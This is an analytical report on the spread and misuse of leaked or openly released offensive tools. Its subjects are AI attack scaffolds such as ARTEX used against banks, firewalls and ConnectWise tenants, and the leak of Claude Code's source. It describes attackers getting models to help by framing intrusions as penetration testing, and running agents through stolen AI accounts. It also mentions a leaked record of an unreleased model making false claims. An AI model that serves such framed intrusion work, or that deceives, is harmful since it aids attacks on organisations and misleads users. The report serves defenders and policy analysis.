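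Defenders can also block a tool without removing any copies of it. Google added the known DarkSword sites to Safe Browsing, a list that Safari and other browsers use to warn people before they open a dangerous page. This works until the attackers move to a new address, which takes some effort each time.

### What defenders gain from a public leak

Publicity about a leaked tool attracts new users, but it also alerts people who can fix the flaws the tool exploits. In the same week that DarkSword reached GitHub, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the vulnerabilities it exploits to the list that federal agencies must patch. Apple extended its fix a week later. Several groups had already used DarkSword for months, but Apple changed its policy only in response to the public exposure.

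Exposing one tool can also lead investigators to another. iVerify discovered DarkSword through a suspicious address on servers that the same Russian group had used for Coruna. It attributes the discovery of both kits to the groups' carelessness. More careful buyers might have kept using them unnoticed.

Buckeye's attacks allow a rough comparison between an exposed vulnerability and a hidden one. In March 2016, the group was exploiting two Windows vulnerabilities. Microsoft patched the one behind the NSA's tools a year later, after the Shadow Brokers had revealed the theft, but didn't patch the other until March 2019. Secrecy doesn't explain all of the two-year difference, since many things affect how soon someone reports a flaw, but customers could do nothing about the second flaw until somebody told Microsoft.

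It is still bad for defenders when someone dumps a working exploit. They do better if the owner of a stolen tool privately warns the software's maker, as the NSA reportedly did, so that a patch is available before the leak. Otherwise they have to patch before new attackers strike. People with automatic updates could do that, but some hospitals had equipment that nobody could update.

### How leaked tools grow old

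Criminals' use of Cobalt Strike fell sharply even though no single patch disabled it, probably because they had other tools and defenders had learned to recognise it.

An exploit also becomes less dangerous as people replace the computers it works on. Windows 11 is not affected by EternalBlue, so an owner who never installed the patch became safe from that exploit by buying a new computer. But the people who replace their machines last are often the ones who cannot patch them, so this does little to protect equipment such as hospital scanners.

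Source code ages more slowly, because its users can keep it up to date, as Mirai's operators have done for ten years.

A leaked tool still works as it ages, but the leak accounts for less of the harm the tool does. A criminal who uses ten-year-old leaked code gains almost nothing from the leak if an equally good tool is available for free. Counting every recent Mirai attack as a consequence of the 2016 release would therefore exaggerate its effect, although the release mattered a great deal in its first months.

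### Software that no patch disarms

Malware source code, attack scaffolds and model weights do not depend on particular flaws as an exploit does, so no patch can disable them. Defenders can fix a vulnerability that a botnet or scaffold is using, but the operator can add an exploit for a different one and keep the rest of the software.

For this kind of software, the column without patching is the better guide. Defences other than patches can still help. Companies can stop leaving factory passwords on cameras, which limits Mirai's spread, and keep backups, which makes ransomware less effective. An AI company can refuse to serve an attack scaffold that depends on its model. But each of these defences prevents only some uses of the software, and the scaffold's owner may be able to switch to an open-weight model, which no company can withdraw.

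Age then becomes the most dependable limit on a leak's spread, but it affects models and scaffolds differently. Newer open-weight models can make a stolen model pointless to use, even though it works as well as it did on the day of the theft. A scaffold can benefit from those newer models, so it can stay useful until somebody publishes a better scaffold or models no longer need one.

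## Openly released AI attack scaffolds

The best evidence about what would happen after an attack scaffold leaked comes from HexStrike AI, CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX, which their developers published openly. They were meant for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report how. Criminals and spies also adopted them, and ARTEX kept spreading after its developer withdrew it. A lack of instructions would probably hinder users of a stolen scaffold less than users of other leaked software, because the model that runs the scaffold can also read and explain its code.

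### What criminals said about HexStrike AI

HexStrike AI, a tool from 2025, connects a language model to many existing security tools, which the model can choose and run. Within hours of its release, Check Point saw people discussing it on criminal forums. They were interested in newly disclosed flaws in Citrix equipment, which companies use for remote access, and some claimed to have broken in already.

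These posts are evidence of interest but not of harm, because people on criminal forums exaggerate to win customers or status. Even a rise in break-ins through Citrix equipment would not have confirmed the posts' claims, because other attackers had exploited one of the flaws before Citrix had a patch.

Firm confirmation came about fifteen months later, in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA had seen attackers use five such scaffolds, including HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. It does not say when attackers first used HexStrike, so the tool's time to first misuse could be a few hours or more than a year.

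### CyberStrikeAI and the FortiGate firewalls

Team Cymru, a company that tracks malicious activity on the internet, saw 21 addresses running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February 2026. It tied one of them to an attacker who was breaking into FortiGate firewalls, the devices that stand between a company's network and the internet.

Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* summarises an investigation of this campaign by Amazon's security researchers. Between 11 January and 18 February, the attacker got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day, without a zero-day. The owners had left the firewalls' management pages open to the internet, with weak or reused passwords and no second check such as a code from a phone. Mirai's operators had taken over cameras through bad passwords ten years earlier, without using AI.

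The attacker went past the firewalls into the companies' networks and looked for password databases and backup systems, which suggests that they were preparing to use ransomware. They used several commercial AI services to plan, write tools and decide what to do next. The tools handled routine jobs but often failed in unusual networks, and the attacker struggled wherever the owners had installed patches or properly restricted access. Arete concludes that AI let someone with little ability to develop exploits work at a scale that would normally take a larger group.

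How much CyberStrikeAI contributed to the campaign is hard to judge from one address. The attacker also had tools that the commercial services had helped to write, and Team Cymru's sightings begin nine days into the campaign, so they cannot show whether the attacker used the scaffold from the start. The other 20 addresses may have belonged to criminals, professional testers or curious people.

### ARTEX from release to withdrawal

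ARTEX is far better documented. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it on GitHub in July 2026, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Greig (2026) dates the release to August in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. According to the FBI, the project collected between 1,500 and 2,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, within ten weeks. If those ten weeks ended when the developer withdrew ARTEX, the release fell in the last days of July, which would explain why the sources give different months.

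An ARTEX user connects a model and writes a goal in ordinary language. The scaffold splits the goal into steps, runs the tools, reads the results and picks the next step. It does this against many targets at once.

The FBI traces malicious use of the tool back to at least August. The tool was released in late July, so the first misuse came about a month later at most. That may be slower than the two to seven days criminals took to use the leaked exploits, but August is only the earliest month of misuse investigators have found, and the tool was still little known.

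On 8 October, days after several South Korean companies disclosed break-ins, the developer said in a public statement that malicious actors had abused the tool. He denied responsibility for their crimes, removed the code and said the project would become closed source.

*ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an English translation appeared the same day. By 24 November, users had forked the translation more than 6,900 times and given it nearly 18,500 stars, around ten times as many as the original had. The FBI also lists other forks, archived copies and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO. The developer could remove only his own copy, as with other takedowns.

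Probably only a small fraction of the 6,900 forks are in use. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 copies that operators had set up and found that they came from 11 forks, though there may be others it did not see.

### Banks in South Korea

Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October 2026. According to Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, the attackers got in through a loan-status service and a mobile system for employees. Both gave out records without properly checking who was asking, a mistake that Vehent, a security engineer, says testers have been reporting for twenty years. According to the FBI, the attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

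The evidence that these attackers used ARTEX is unusually direct because CrowdStrike, a security company, recovered the tool's settings and session histories from the attackers' own servers. For most of the tools leaked in earlier years, researchers had to infer who used them from traces on victims' machines.

### ConnectWise and its customers

ConnectWise sells software that IT companies use to look after their customers' computers, so a break-in there can give an attacker access to many businesses. Jones (2026) reports in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users* that in October an attacker used stolen credentials to get into tenants, the separate areas a cloud service keeps for each customer, and ConnectWise suspended its Cloud Backup service. Two days later, Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, its name for a group aligned with the Chinese state, in *AI-driven,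 large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026).

Storm-0940's agents targeted more than 2,250 tenants, making 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. Microsoft said most of the group's targeting failed, as quoted in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). But the group gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations, in several cases less than three hours after first targeting them.

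Accounts differ on whether the attackers entered more than 2,250 downstream tenants or only tried to. In one version of the FBI's alert of 13 November, the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", which would make it one of the largest break-ins of the year. In the text that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted on 19 November, it instead "resulted in attempted sign-ins" to those tenants. This second wording appears to be the current one, and it is better supported because it agrees with Microsoft's investigation as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* and elsewhere. The error may have come from Microsoft's own phrasing. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes the company as writing that the group could "reach" more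 than 2,250 tenants. Nobody has published the number of tenants the group entered.

### Other groups that used ARTEX

CrowdStrike found ARTEX in an October campaign by a China-based group it calls Vapor Panda. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malware at nine of them, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

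Amazon described several separate groups with links to China. Some stole credentials for AI services, then used those accounts to run the agents that searched for more credentials. Another campaign used live deepfakes to try to get past cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks. Greig also mentions attacks on Japanese financial institutions.

It is impossible to tell how many distinct groups these reports describe, because Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Amazon each name or describe attackers in their own way, and two reports may concern the same people. But bank thieves, a state-aligned espionage group and credential thieves have different aims, and all were using ARTEX within about three months of its release. DarkSword took four months after its leak to reach seven or eight known operators, so it did not clearly spread more slowly than ARTEX.

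### The models it ran on

ARTEX works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as with DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. Chinese models, mainly the DeepSeek Flash family, were the most common on servers that attackers controlled. The FBI attributes this to a good balance of ability and low cost, and to the lack of visible refusals when attackers presented the work as penetration testing. The attackers in South Korea relied mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in supporting roles.

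Vehent concludes from this that closing attackers' accounts does nothing against those who run an open-weight model on their own computers. Since 2024, AI companies have stopped many attackers by closing their accounts, including those behind a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that ran 80 to 90 percent autonomously on Anthropic's model.

He is right about what open-weight models make possible, but the ARTEX cases do not show that most attackers run their own models. Knowing which model an attacker used is not enough to tell where it was running, since anyone can also pay a company for access to DeepSeek's models. The thieves that Amazon observed were still using hosted models through other people's accounts. They must have found this easier or cheaper than running their own. Because a company can notice that an account has been stolen, AI companies still have some control over attackers,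 though less than when attackers signed up under false names.

### Counting consoles

Operators control ARTEX through a web page called a console. Many leave the console open to the internet. Several internet-scanning companies have published counts of these exposed consoles, ranging from about 800 to more than 8,000.

| Count by | Period | What it measures | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | Early November | Hosts with a visible console | 1,465 |
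| Lake | Early November | Distinct deployments | About 815 |
| Check Point | To early November | Systems that had hosted ARTEX at any time | 2,557 |
| Check Point | Early November | Systems still live | 1,608 |
| FBI | Early November | Visible consoles, from others' research | Over 1,600 |
| Arete | After 13 November | Addresses "potentially hosting" ARTEX | About 4,100 |
| The Hacker News | Week to 24 November | Consoles online | About 4,200 |
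| The Hacker News | 1 June to 24 November | All consoles seen | 8,427 |
| The Hacker News | 8 October to 24 November | Consoles first seen after the withdrawal | 7,596 |

The early November figures agree fairly well. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) reports that Censys counted 1,465 hosts, or roughly 815 deployments after she adjusted for installations that appear at more than one address. Greig also attributes the FBI's figure of over 1,600 to Censys, but that figure better matches the 1,608 live systems reported in Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), published the same day as Lake's report.

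The largest figures come from researchers whose work The Hacker News links to the security company Intezer. They counted 8,427 consoles by searching stored scans for an icon that every version of ARTEX displays, including renamed ones. This running total includes consoles that had long since closed, and it counts a console again each time it moved to a new address. Half of all consoles stayed reachable for no more than eight days. If Censys's ratio of deployments to hosts applied here, the total would be about 4,700. The real number of installations is probably lower still, because Censys counted at one moment and its ratio therefore accounts for fewer moves.

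Counts of ARTEX installations cannot set an upper or lower limit on the number of attackers. Companies' own testers run ARTEX, as do researchers who want to study it. *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, published by the testing company TrustedSec on 19 November, discusses what defenders can learn by running such scaffolds themselves. One criminal group may have dozens of consoles, while careful attackers hide theirs behind a firewall, where scans cannot find them. Poireault (2026), in *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, is right that far more people had the tool than investigators had caught attacking with it, but this would be true of any popular penetration-testing tool.

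### Whether the withdrawal backfired

Fewer than 10 new ARTEX consoles appeared each week in August. After the withdrawal, which The Hacker News says was supposed to slow ARTEX down, between 900 and 1,300 appeared each week.

The same data show that fast growth began earlier. Researchers first saw 831 of the consoles before 8 October. At most a few dozen of these can date from August, and few people can have had the tool before then, so nearly 800 must have appeared in the five and a half weeks from the start of September. That is more than 140 a week, over fourteen times ARTEX's August rate, while the original was still on GitHub.

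Publicity is a more likely cause of the later growth than the withdrawal. The South Korean breaches made national news around the beginning of October, Microsoft published its report on 21 October, and the FBI issued its alert on 13 November. A week after that alert, people were forking the English translation about once every two minutes. Many of them may have been defenders who had just read the warnings. The withdrawal may have added to the publicity. The free translation made the tool easier to use for people who cannot read Chinese, although 80 percent of the consoles whose language the researchers could identify still had the Chinese interface.

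Some of the growth may also come from better scanning. The increase from Censys's 1,465 hosts to Arete's 4,100 addresses, nearly a tripling in a few weeks, is hard to explain by new consoles alone. The Intezer data imply at most about 3,500 new consoles in the nineteen days from 5 to 24 November, and many of those would have closed within the period, as would many older ones, so a net increase of more than 2,600 is unlikely. The companies were probably counting different things, since a tally of every console seen during a week will exceed a count at a single moment. People scanning the internet had also become more interested in finding ARTEX by then.

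The rise within the Intezer data is harder to dismiss, because the researchers applied one method to the whole period. The data could still somewhat overstate the rise if the scans became more frequent, since frequent scans catch more of the consoles that exist for only a few days. But no plausible change in scanning could explain an increase from 10 a week to 1,000, so many more people were installing ARTEX.

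It is unclear whether the withdrawal kept the tool from any attackers. Storm-0940 was breaking into organisations by September, and the attackers in South Korea had finished at least some of their work by early October, so neither group needed a copy made after the 8th. To find out, researchers would have to identify attackers who first obtained the tool later, and they can't do that from the console counts.

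### Whether the attacks were new

The government agencies that have investigated these attacks largely agree that the methods were old. CISA states that the scaffolds change only the speed of attacks, the number of targets and the variety of routes attackers try, not the techniques they use or the vulnerabilities they target. A week earlier, on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all it had seen. Swiss, Italian and German agencies have also described familiar attacks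 that now move faster, according to Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026).

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, treats ARTEX as "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. The bureau uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, whatever its capability. The notice describes attacks that rapidly combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control. The Hacker News points out that people still chose the targets and oversaw the agents in the campaigns documented so far.

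None of these agencies has published a count that outsiders could check. The FBI's notice names no victims. According to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026), CISA says it has responded to "numerous" incidents at federal, state and local bodies and critical infrastructure operators, but it does not separate attempts from successful break-ins, and its spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected. The rise since September is probably real, because agencies in several countries and competing companies all report it, but its size is unknown.

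ARTEX's methods are old, but organisations may still struggle to stop it. Its activity is conspicuous, so a security team might well receive alerts, but three hours is very little time to respond if they arrive on a Saturday night. This is why the FBI now advises organisations to cut off stolen credentials and isolate affected computers automatically, and to have staff review the decision afterwards. The FBI also found that ARTEX is good at finding weaknesses in systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, old services and applications that employees use. A person planning an attack by hand might not have thought these worth the time. The British agency says good practice would prevent most of the attacks, but an organisation would have to apply it to all its systems, including those it has forgotten about.

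### How much of the harm came from the scaffold

Every well-documented case involved a weakness that the victim or a supplier could have removed beforehand. But poor defences cannot explain the timing, because weaknesses like the FortiGate owners' bad passwords and the South Korean banks' careless web services have existed for decades, and attacks rose markedly in the autumn of 2026.

Better cheap models explain the timing of the attacks more easily than the release of scaffolds does. HexStrike, a free attack scaffold, became available to anyone in 2025, but agencies didn't report a wave of incidents until a year later. If a public scaffold were all that attackers had lacked, the wave should have come sooner. Attackers also succeeded without any of these scaffolds. Taiwan's government confirmed a nearly autonomous attack in July 2026, a month before the earliest misuse of ARTEX that the FBI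 knows of. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that agents mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 accounts and stole more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. The state-sponsored campaign that used Anthropic's model happened even earlier.

The argument from HexStrike has a gap, because ARTEX may be the better scaffold. It is the newest scaffold researchers have tracked and has by far the most visible consoles, although its rivals can use the same models. Something about ARTEX attracted people, whether its quality, its Chinese interface or its notoriety. But its popularity doesn't mean it caused extra harm. CISA names four other scaffolds that attackers have used, so most people who chose ARTEX could have chosen another.

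A scaffold clearly adds volume. CrowdStrike's figures imply that Vapor Panda planted malware in at most 4.5 percent of the organisations it targeted. If that rate held for any number of targets, a group whose staff could handle 20 would expect 0.9 successes and have a 40 percent chance of none. With 200 targets, it would expect nine. The group would do ten times as much damage even though its individual attacks were no more sophisticated. Justin Elze of TrustedSec calls this "volume of fire", meaning the number and breadth of attempts, including follow-up requests that change with the results.

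A published scaffold mostly saves an established group the work of writing one. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021. In a statement quoted in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026), Microsoft described attackers as adding agents to "existing offensive security workflows". Such a group could probably have built or adapted something similar with a coding model's help, perhaps a few weeks or months later. Keeping a scaffold secret might not preserve even that delay if its design is easy to reproduce.

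People with little skill have more to gain, because ARTEX can carry out nearly a whole attack, as Mirai did for botnets. The FBI and Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) both warn that such scaffolds lower the skill an attacker needs. This is plausible, but the best-described attacker of limited skill so far, who broke into the FortiGate firewalls, was already good at automation and relied heavily on commercial AI services. The ARTEX users investigators have described in most detail are organised groups. If the tool has created many new attackers, they are probably among the thousands who installed it after October, about whom almost nothing is known.

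## The Claude Code leak and the value of a secret scaffold

The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked on 31 March 2026. The leak is a better test of what outsiders gain when a company loses a secret scaffold than the release of ARTEX and its rivals, which were free from the start. Claude Code runs on a programmer's own computer, where it reads and edits files, runs commands and sends requests to Anthropic's models.

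### What leaked

Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in a routine update to Claude Code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The file pointed to an archive of the program's original source code, which Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* puts at about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file and announced it on X.

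Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the model weights did not leak either. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

The leak gave outsiders a version of Claude Code that they could easily read and change. Anyone could already install and run the program, whereas the NSA dump gave strangers tools they had been unable to use. Outside developers had already reverse-engineered an earlier version of Claude Code, and Axios concluded that the real news was Anthropic's plans. The code contained dozens of features that looked finished but had not shipped, including an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user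 is away. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the files also recorded that one version of an unreleased model made false or exaggerated claims roughly 30 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for an earlier version.

One part of the code did depend on secrecy. According to Trend Micro, Claude Code could add fake tool definitions to its traffic to spoil it as training data for competitors' models. Competitors who know about the fakes can try to filter them out.

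### Copies, takedowns and a rewrite

People copied the source to GitHub within hours. By early the next day, a post on X that linked to it had more than 29 million views, according to the Guardian report in HKU's *Claude’s code* (2026). Published fork counts differ by a factor of two, and none comes with an explanation of which repositories it covers. Some may include forks that people had made of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository for ordinary reasons before the leak.

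The best-known takedown figure is the more than 8,100 removal requests cited in heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, but nearly all of them were apparently mistakes. The repository that Anthropic named in its notice belonged to the same network of forks as Anthropic's own public repository, so the notice also hit thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic counters massive code leak with 8000 copyright takedowns* reports that Anthropic withdrew the notice for everything except one repository and 96 forks.

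Takedowns were even less useful against rewrites. A Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used an AI tool to translate the code into Python and published the result as Claw-Code, according to IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'*. A translation shares little text with the original, so a search for copies may miss it. The article calls such rewrites "clean-room" work, but that term normally means the programmers have never seen the original, which hardly fits a translation of leaked source. Claw-Code became popular immediately, but its popularity does not show that it worked as well as Claude Code.

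### Malware passed off as the leaked code

Within 24 hours of the leak, criminals were offering fake copies on GitHub. They advertised the leaked source with paid features unlocked, but the download contained programs that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and let the criminals route their traffic through the victim's computer. The security company Zscaler found one of the GitHub pages near the top of Google's results for searches about the leak.

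Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related names created in the week after the leak, and confirmed that two of them distributed malware. The criminals responsible had probably been running this scheme since February, using the names of more than 25 software brands. They relied on the public's interest in the leaked code and, in Trend Micro's words, "did not need the source code itself".

This one-day delay measures how fast criminals exploit a news story. They would have done the same with a leak that contained nothing useful, so the delay should not count as a time to first misuse.

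### What outsiders gained

Eight months after the leak, no public report seems to identify a rival, an attacker or an independent developer who gained an important ability from the leaked source. That is weak evidence that nobody did, because a company that learned from a competitor's leaked code would have good legal reasons to keep quiet, and its customers could not tell where an improvement came from.

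Claude Code's rivals improved in 2026. The Information reported that OpenAI had made its coding agent, Codex, a stronger competitor and that Chinese open models had become much more capable, though many companies stayed with Claude Code. The report does not link these improvements to the leak, and there are other obvious explanations, such as better models.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven scaffolds and traces how eight of them changed in the three months to July 2026. Codex adopted Claude Code's names for its hooks (the points where users can attach their own commands) word for word. It also gained a tool for importing Claude Code's settings and past sessions. OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, added support for Claude Code's plugin format. These are clear cases of imitation, but the developers copied parts that customers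 see and write for, so they didn't need the leaked source.

Researchers are the clearest beneficiaries of the leak. Barbaste and colleagues studied Claude Code using what they call a "circulated" snapshot of its source, presumably the leaked one. A separate study, which covered thirteen scaffolds, had to leave Claude Code out because Anthropic had not published the code.

Zscaler and Trend Micro both warned that attackers would read the source to find flaws in Claude Code and use them against programmers who run it. Neither reports such an attack. Anthropic can patch these flaws, but it cannot take back what readers have learned about how to build a coding agent.

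### How much a scaffold adds

If Claude Code's design added little to what public scaffolds already offered, that would explain why nobody visibly gained from the leak. Work published in 2023 examined how much a finished model gains from tools, prompts and other additions without further training. Researchers have since tested this by running the same model in several scaffolds.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful of these comparisons. Its benchmark has 642 tasks from real software projects. The agent receives a description of a change, edits the code, and passes if the edited code satisfies hidden tests. The paper tests three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, in each of three public scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent gives the model little more than a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing files.

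Changing the scaffold moved GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7. Inkling, the weakest model, scored 84.1 percent with Pi and 91.6 percent with OpenCode. Changing the model while keeping the scaffold fixed moved the score by 6 to 12.5 points.

Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation between solved and failed attempts each factor accounts for. The task accounts for 31.7 percent, the model for 2.65 percent, the scaffold for 0.29 percent, and the particular pairing of model and scaffold for 0.36 percent. None of these explains the remaining 65 percent, which is variation between individual attempts. By this measure, the choice of model mattered about nine times as much as the choice of scaffold.

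That ratio probably understates what scaffolds can do, because these models already solve most of the tasks and have little room to improve. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 32 with OpenCode and 21 with Pi, a difference of more than 21 percentage points. The two stronger models' scores varied by at most four tasks.

Other studies report much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of a set of coding tasks in a scaffold built for coding and 34 percent in a general-purpose one. *Mingbird* (2026) reports a comparison of five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a test of general assistant work, in which the same model's score varied by up to 28 points between scaffolds. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects developers' self-reported scores,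 which are less comparable. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests whether models follow a bank's conduct rules in 156 cases.

| Source | Task | Model | Lowest and highest score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | Coding | GLM-5.3 | 95.6% and 96.6% | 0.9 |
| Dan and colleagues | Coding | Kimi K3 | 96.0% and 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Dan and colleagues | Coding | Inkling | 84.1% and 91.6% | 7.5 |
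| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Coding | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% and 68% | 34 |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Coding | GPT-5 Medium | 12% and 46% | 34 |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | Coding | GPT-4o | 23.2% and 38.8% | 15.6 |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | Coding | Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% and 77.6% | 4.4 |
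| *The Harness Is the Model* | Bank conduct rules | DeepSeek v4-flash | 84.6% and 92.9% | 8.3 |
| *The Harness Is the Model* | Bank conduct rules | DeepSeek v4.1-flash | 87.8% and 89.7% | 1.9 |

The biggest differences in the table come from comparing a suitable scaffold with an unsuitable one. They show that a bad scaffold can hide half of what a model can do, but they aren't evidence that an excellent scaffold would double a model's performance. Strong recent models' scores mostly vary by a few points between scaffolds designed for the task. Of the four models in the banking test, DeepSeek v4.1-flash, which the attackers in South Korea mainly used, was the least sensitive to the choice of scaffold. However, that test measured how well models follow a bank's rules, which is a very different task from breaking into a bank.

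A scaffold can affect the resources a model uses more than its scores. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens, the units of text that models process, per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent. *BankerToolBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in three scaffolds on investment-banking work and found that the choice of scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a large effect on running time. An attacker who relies on making many attempts, as ARTEX's users do, might gain more from a cheaper scaffold than from one that performs slightly better.

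### Whether better models need scaffolds less

In coding, the advantage of an elaborate scaffold seems to shrink as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared public scores on an older benchmark of the same kind. OpenHands beat mini-swe-agent by 13.6 points when both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.47 points with a stronger model. If this continued for every kind of task, a stolen scaffold would lose its value without anyone intervening.

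But Hu and colleagues found the opposite on more open-ended work, such as writing a whole program from scratch. There, only the stronger models could make good use of a complex scaffold, so its benefit grew with the model's ability. Breaking into an unfamiliar network is more like open-ended work than fixing a described fault, which is a reason not to assume that attack scaffolds will soon be obsolete.

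A small improvement at each step also matters more in a long task. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps in a row to succeed, and each step is independent of the others. If each step has a 95 percent chance of success, the whole attack has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, chance. A scaffold that raised the chance per step to 97.5 percent would raise the total to about 60 percent. Real agents can retry a failed step or find another route, which makes the difference smaller, but scores on short tasks may still understate how much a scaffold helps with long ones.

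None of these comparisons tests an attack scaffold, so every conclusion about them is an extrapolation from programming and office work.

### Reasons to keep a scaffold secret

A scaffold can make a model more capable without retraining it. Someone who steals a good scaffold can therefore improve every compatible model they have access to, without a large data centre.

A scaffold can also keep working as models change. Barbaste and colleagues describe a project in which Lin and others automatically improved a scaffold, starting from a bare command line, and found that it also helped models from other families. ARTEX also runs on models from several companies.

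The owner of a leaked scaffold cannot disable it by cutting off access to the owner's model, because a stolen copy can switch to somebody else's. Anyone with the source can also remove the checks that ask the user's permission before a risky action. Some public scaffolds never had such checks, so removing them matters less than it may seem.

### Reasons not to bother

The strongest objection is that outsiders can rebuild a scaffold with little effort. The core of mini-swe-agent is about 100 lines long, and its developers report that it solves more than 74 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. OpenAI reported 69.1 percent for Codex, which has about a million lines. Barbaste and colleagues warn that the two results used different models and cannot be compared directly. But they also observe that much of the extra code in commercial products serves safety,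 convenience and reliability for users. The half-million lines that leaked from Anthropic are therefore a poor measure of how much ability leaked with them.

Hu and colleagues tested rebuilding more directly by adding five components, modelled on commercial products, to mini-swe-agent. On 200 tasks that required writing a whole program, the modified version scored 7.37 points higher than the original with one model and 6.21 points higher with another. These gains recovered most of the advantage of a full commercial-grade scaffold. Some components they tried made results worse, so a builder still has to experiment to find out which ones help, and a leaked design would save some of that work.

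Good scaffolds are also available for free. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists Codex's command-line version as open source, so Claude Code's rivals could study a leading competitor before the leak. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that Qwen Code, from a different developer, began as a fork of Google's Gemini CLI. In Dan and colleagues' main results, Anthropic's Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of tasks in Claude Code. Kimi K3 solved 97.5 percent in mini-swe-agent, and anyone can download both that model and that scaffold.

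*From Question Answering to Task Completion* puts the advantage of companies' own scaffolds over the best open ones at 2 to 4 percent for Claude and Gemini models. This is the figure closest to what a thief would gain, because anyone can already use the best open scaffold. Part of the advantage comes from using more computing power, for example to produce several solutions and choose the best, and a thief would have to pay for that too. The survey reports a larger advantage for some other models, such as GPT-5, which scored 80.0 percent with the company's scaffold and 72.8 percent with an open one, though the model versions and settings differed.

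Secrecy also makes models harder to test accurately. An evaluator who tried Claude Sonnet 4.5 only in the general-purpose scaffold would have underestimated its coding ability by half. The same mistake in a test for dangerous abilities could lead a company to release a model it should have held back. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds and found that each scaffold tended to fail in its own way, whichever model it used. Evaluators who do not know the scaffold may blame the model for such failures. Defenders have a similar complaint, since companies that test their own networks need tools at least as good as the attackers'.

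This is an argument for giving evaluators and defenders access to the scaffold, which does not require publishing it. Each organisation that receives a private copy is another place the scaffold could leak from, as exploits meant for governments did from Trenchant. The owner can reduce that risk by letting outsiders use the scaffold on the owner's servers without giving them the code.

### When secrecy buys useful time

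A leak does harm by giving attackers a capability sooner. If they would have built or downloaded something as good two months later anyway, the leak put them two months ahead.

For a general coding scaffold, that period is probably close to zero. Claude Code's customers could already run it, competitors could read the source of similar products, and the measured differences between good scaffolds are small. A company may still want to hide its plans and code from competitors for commercial reasons, but those have little bearing on public safety.

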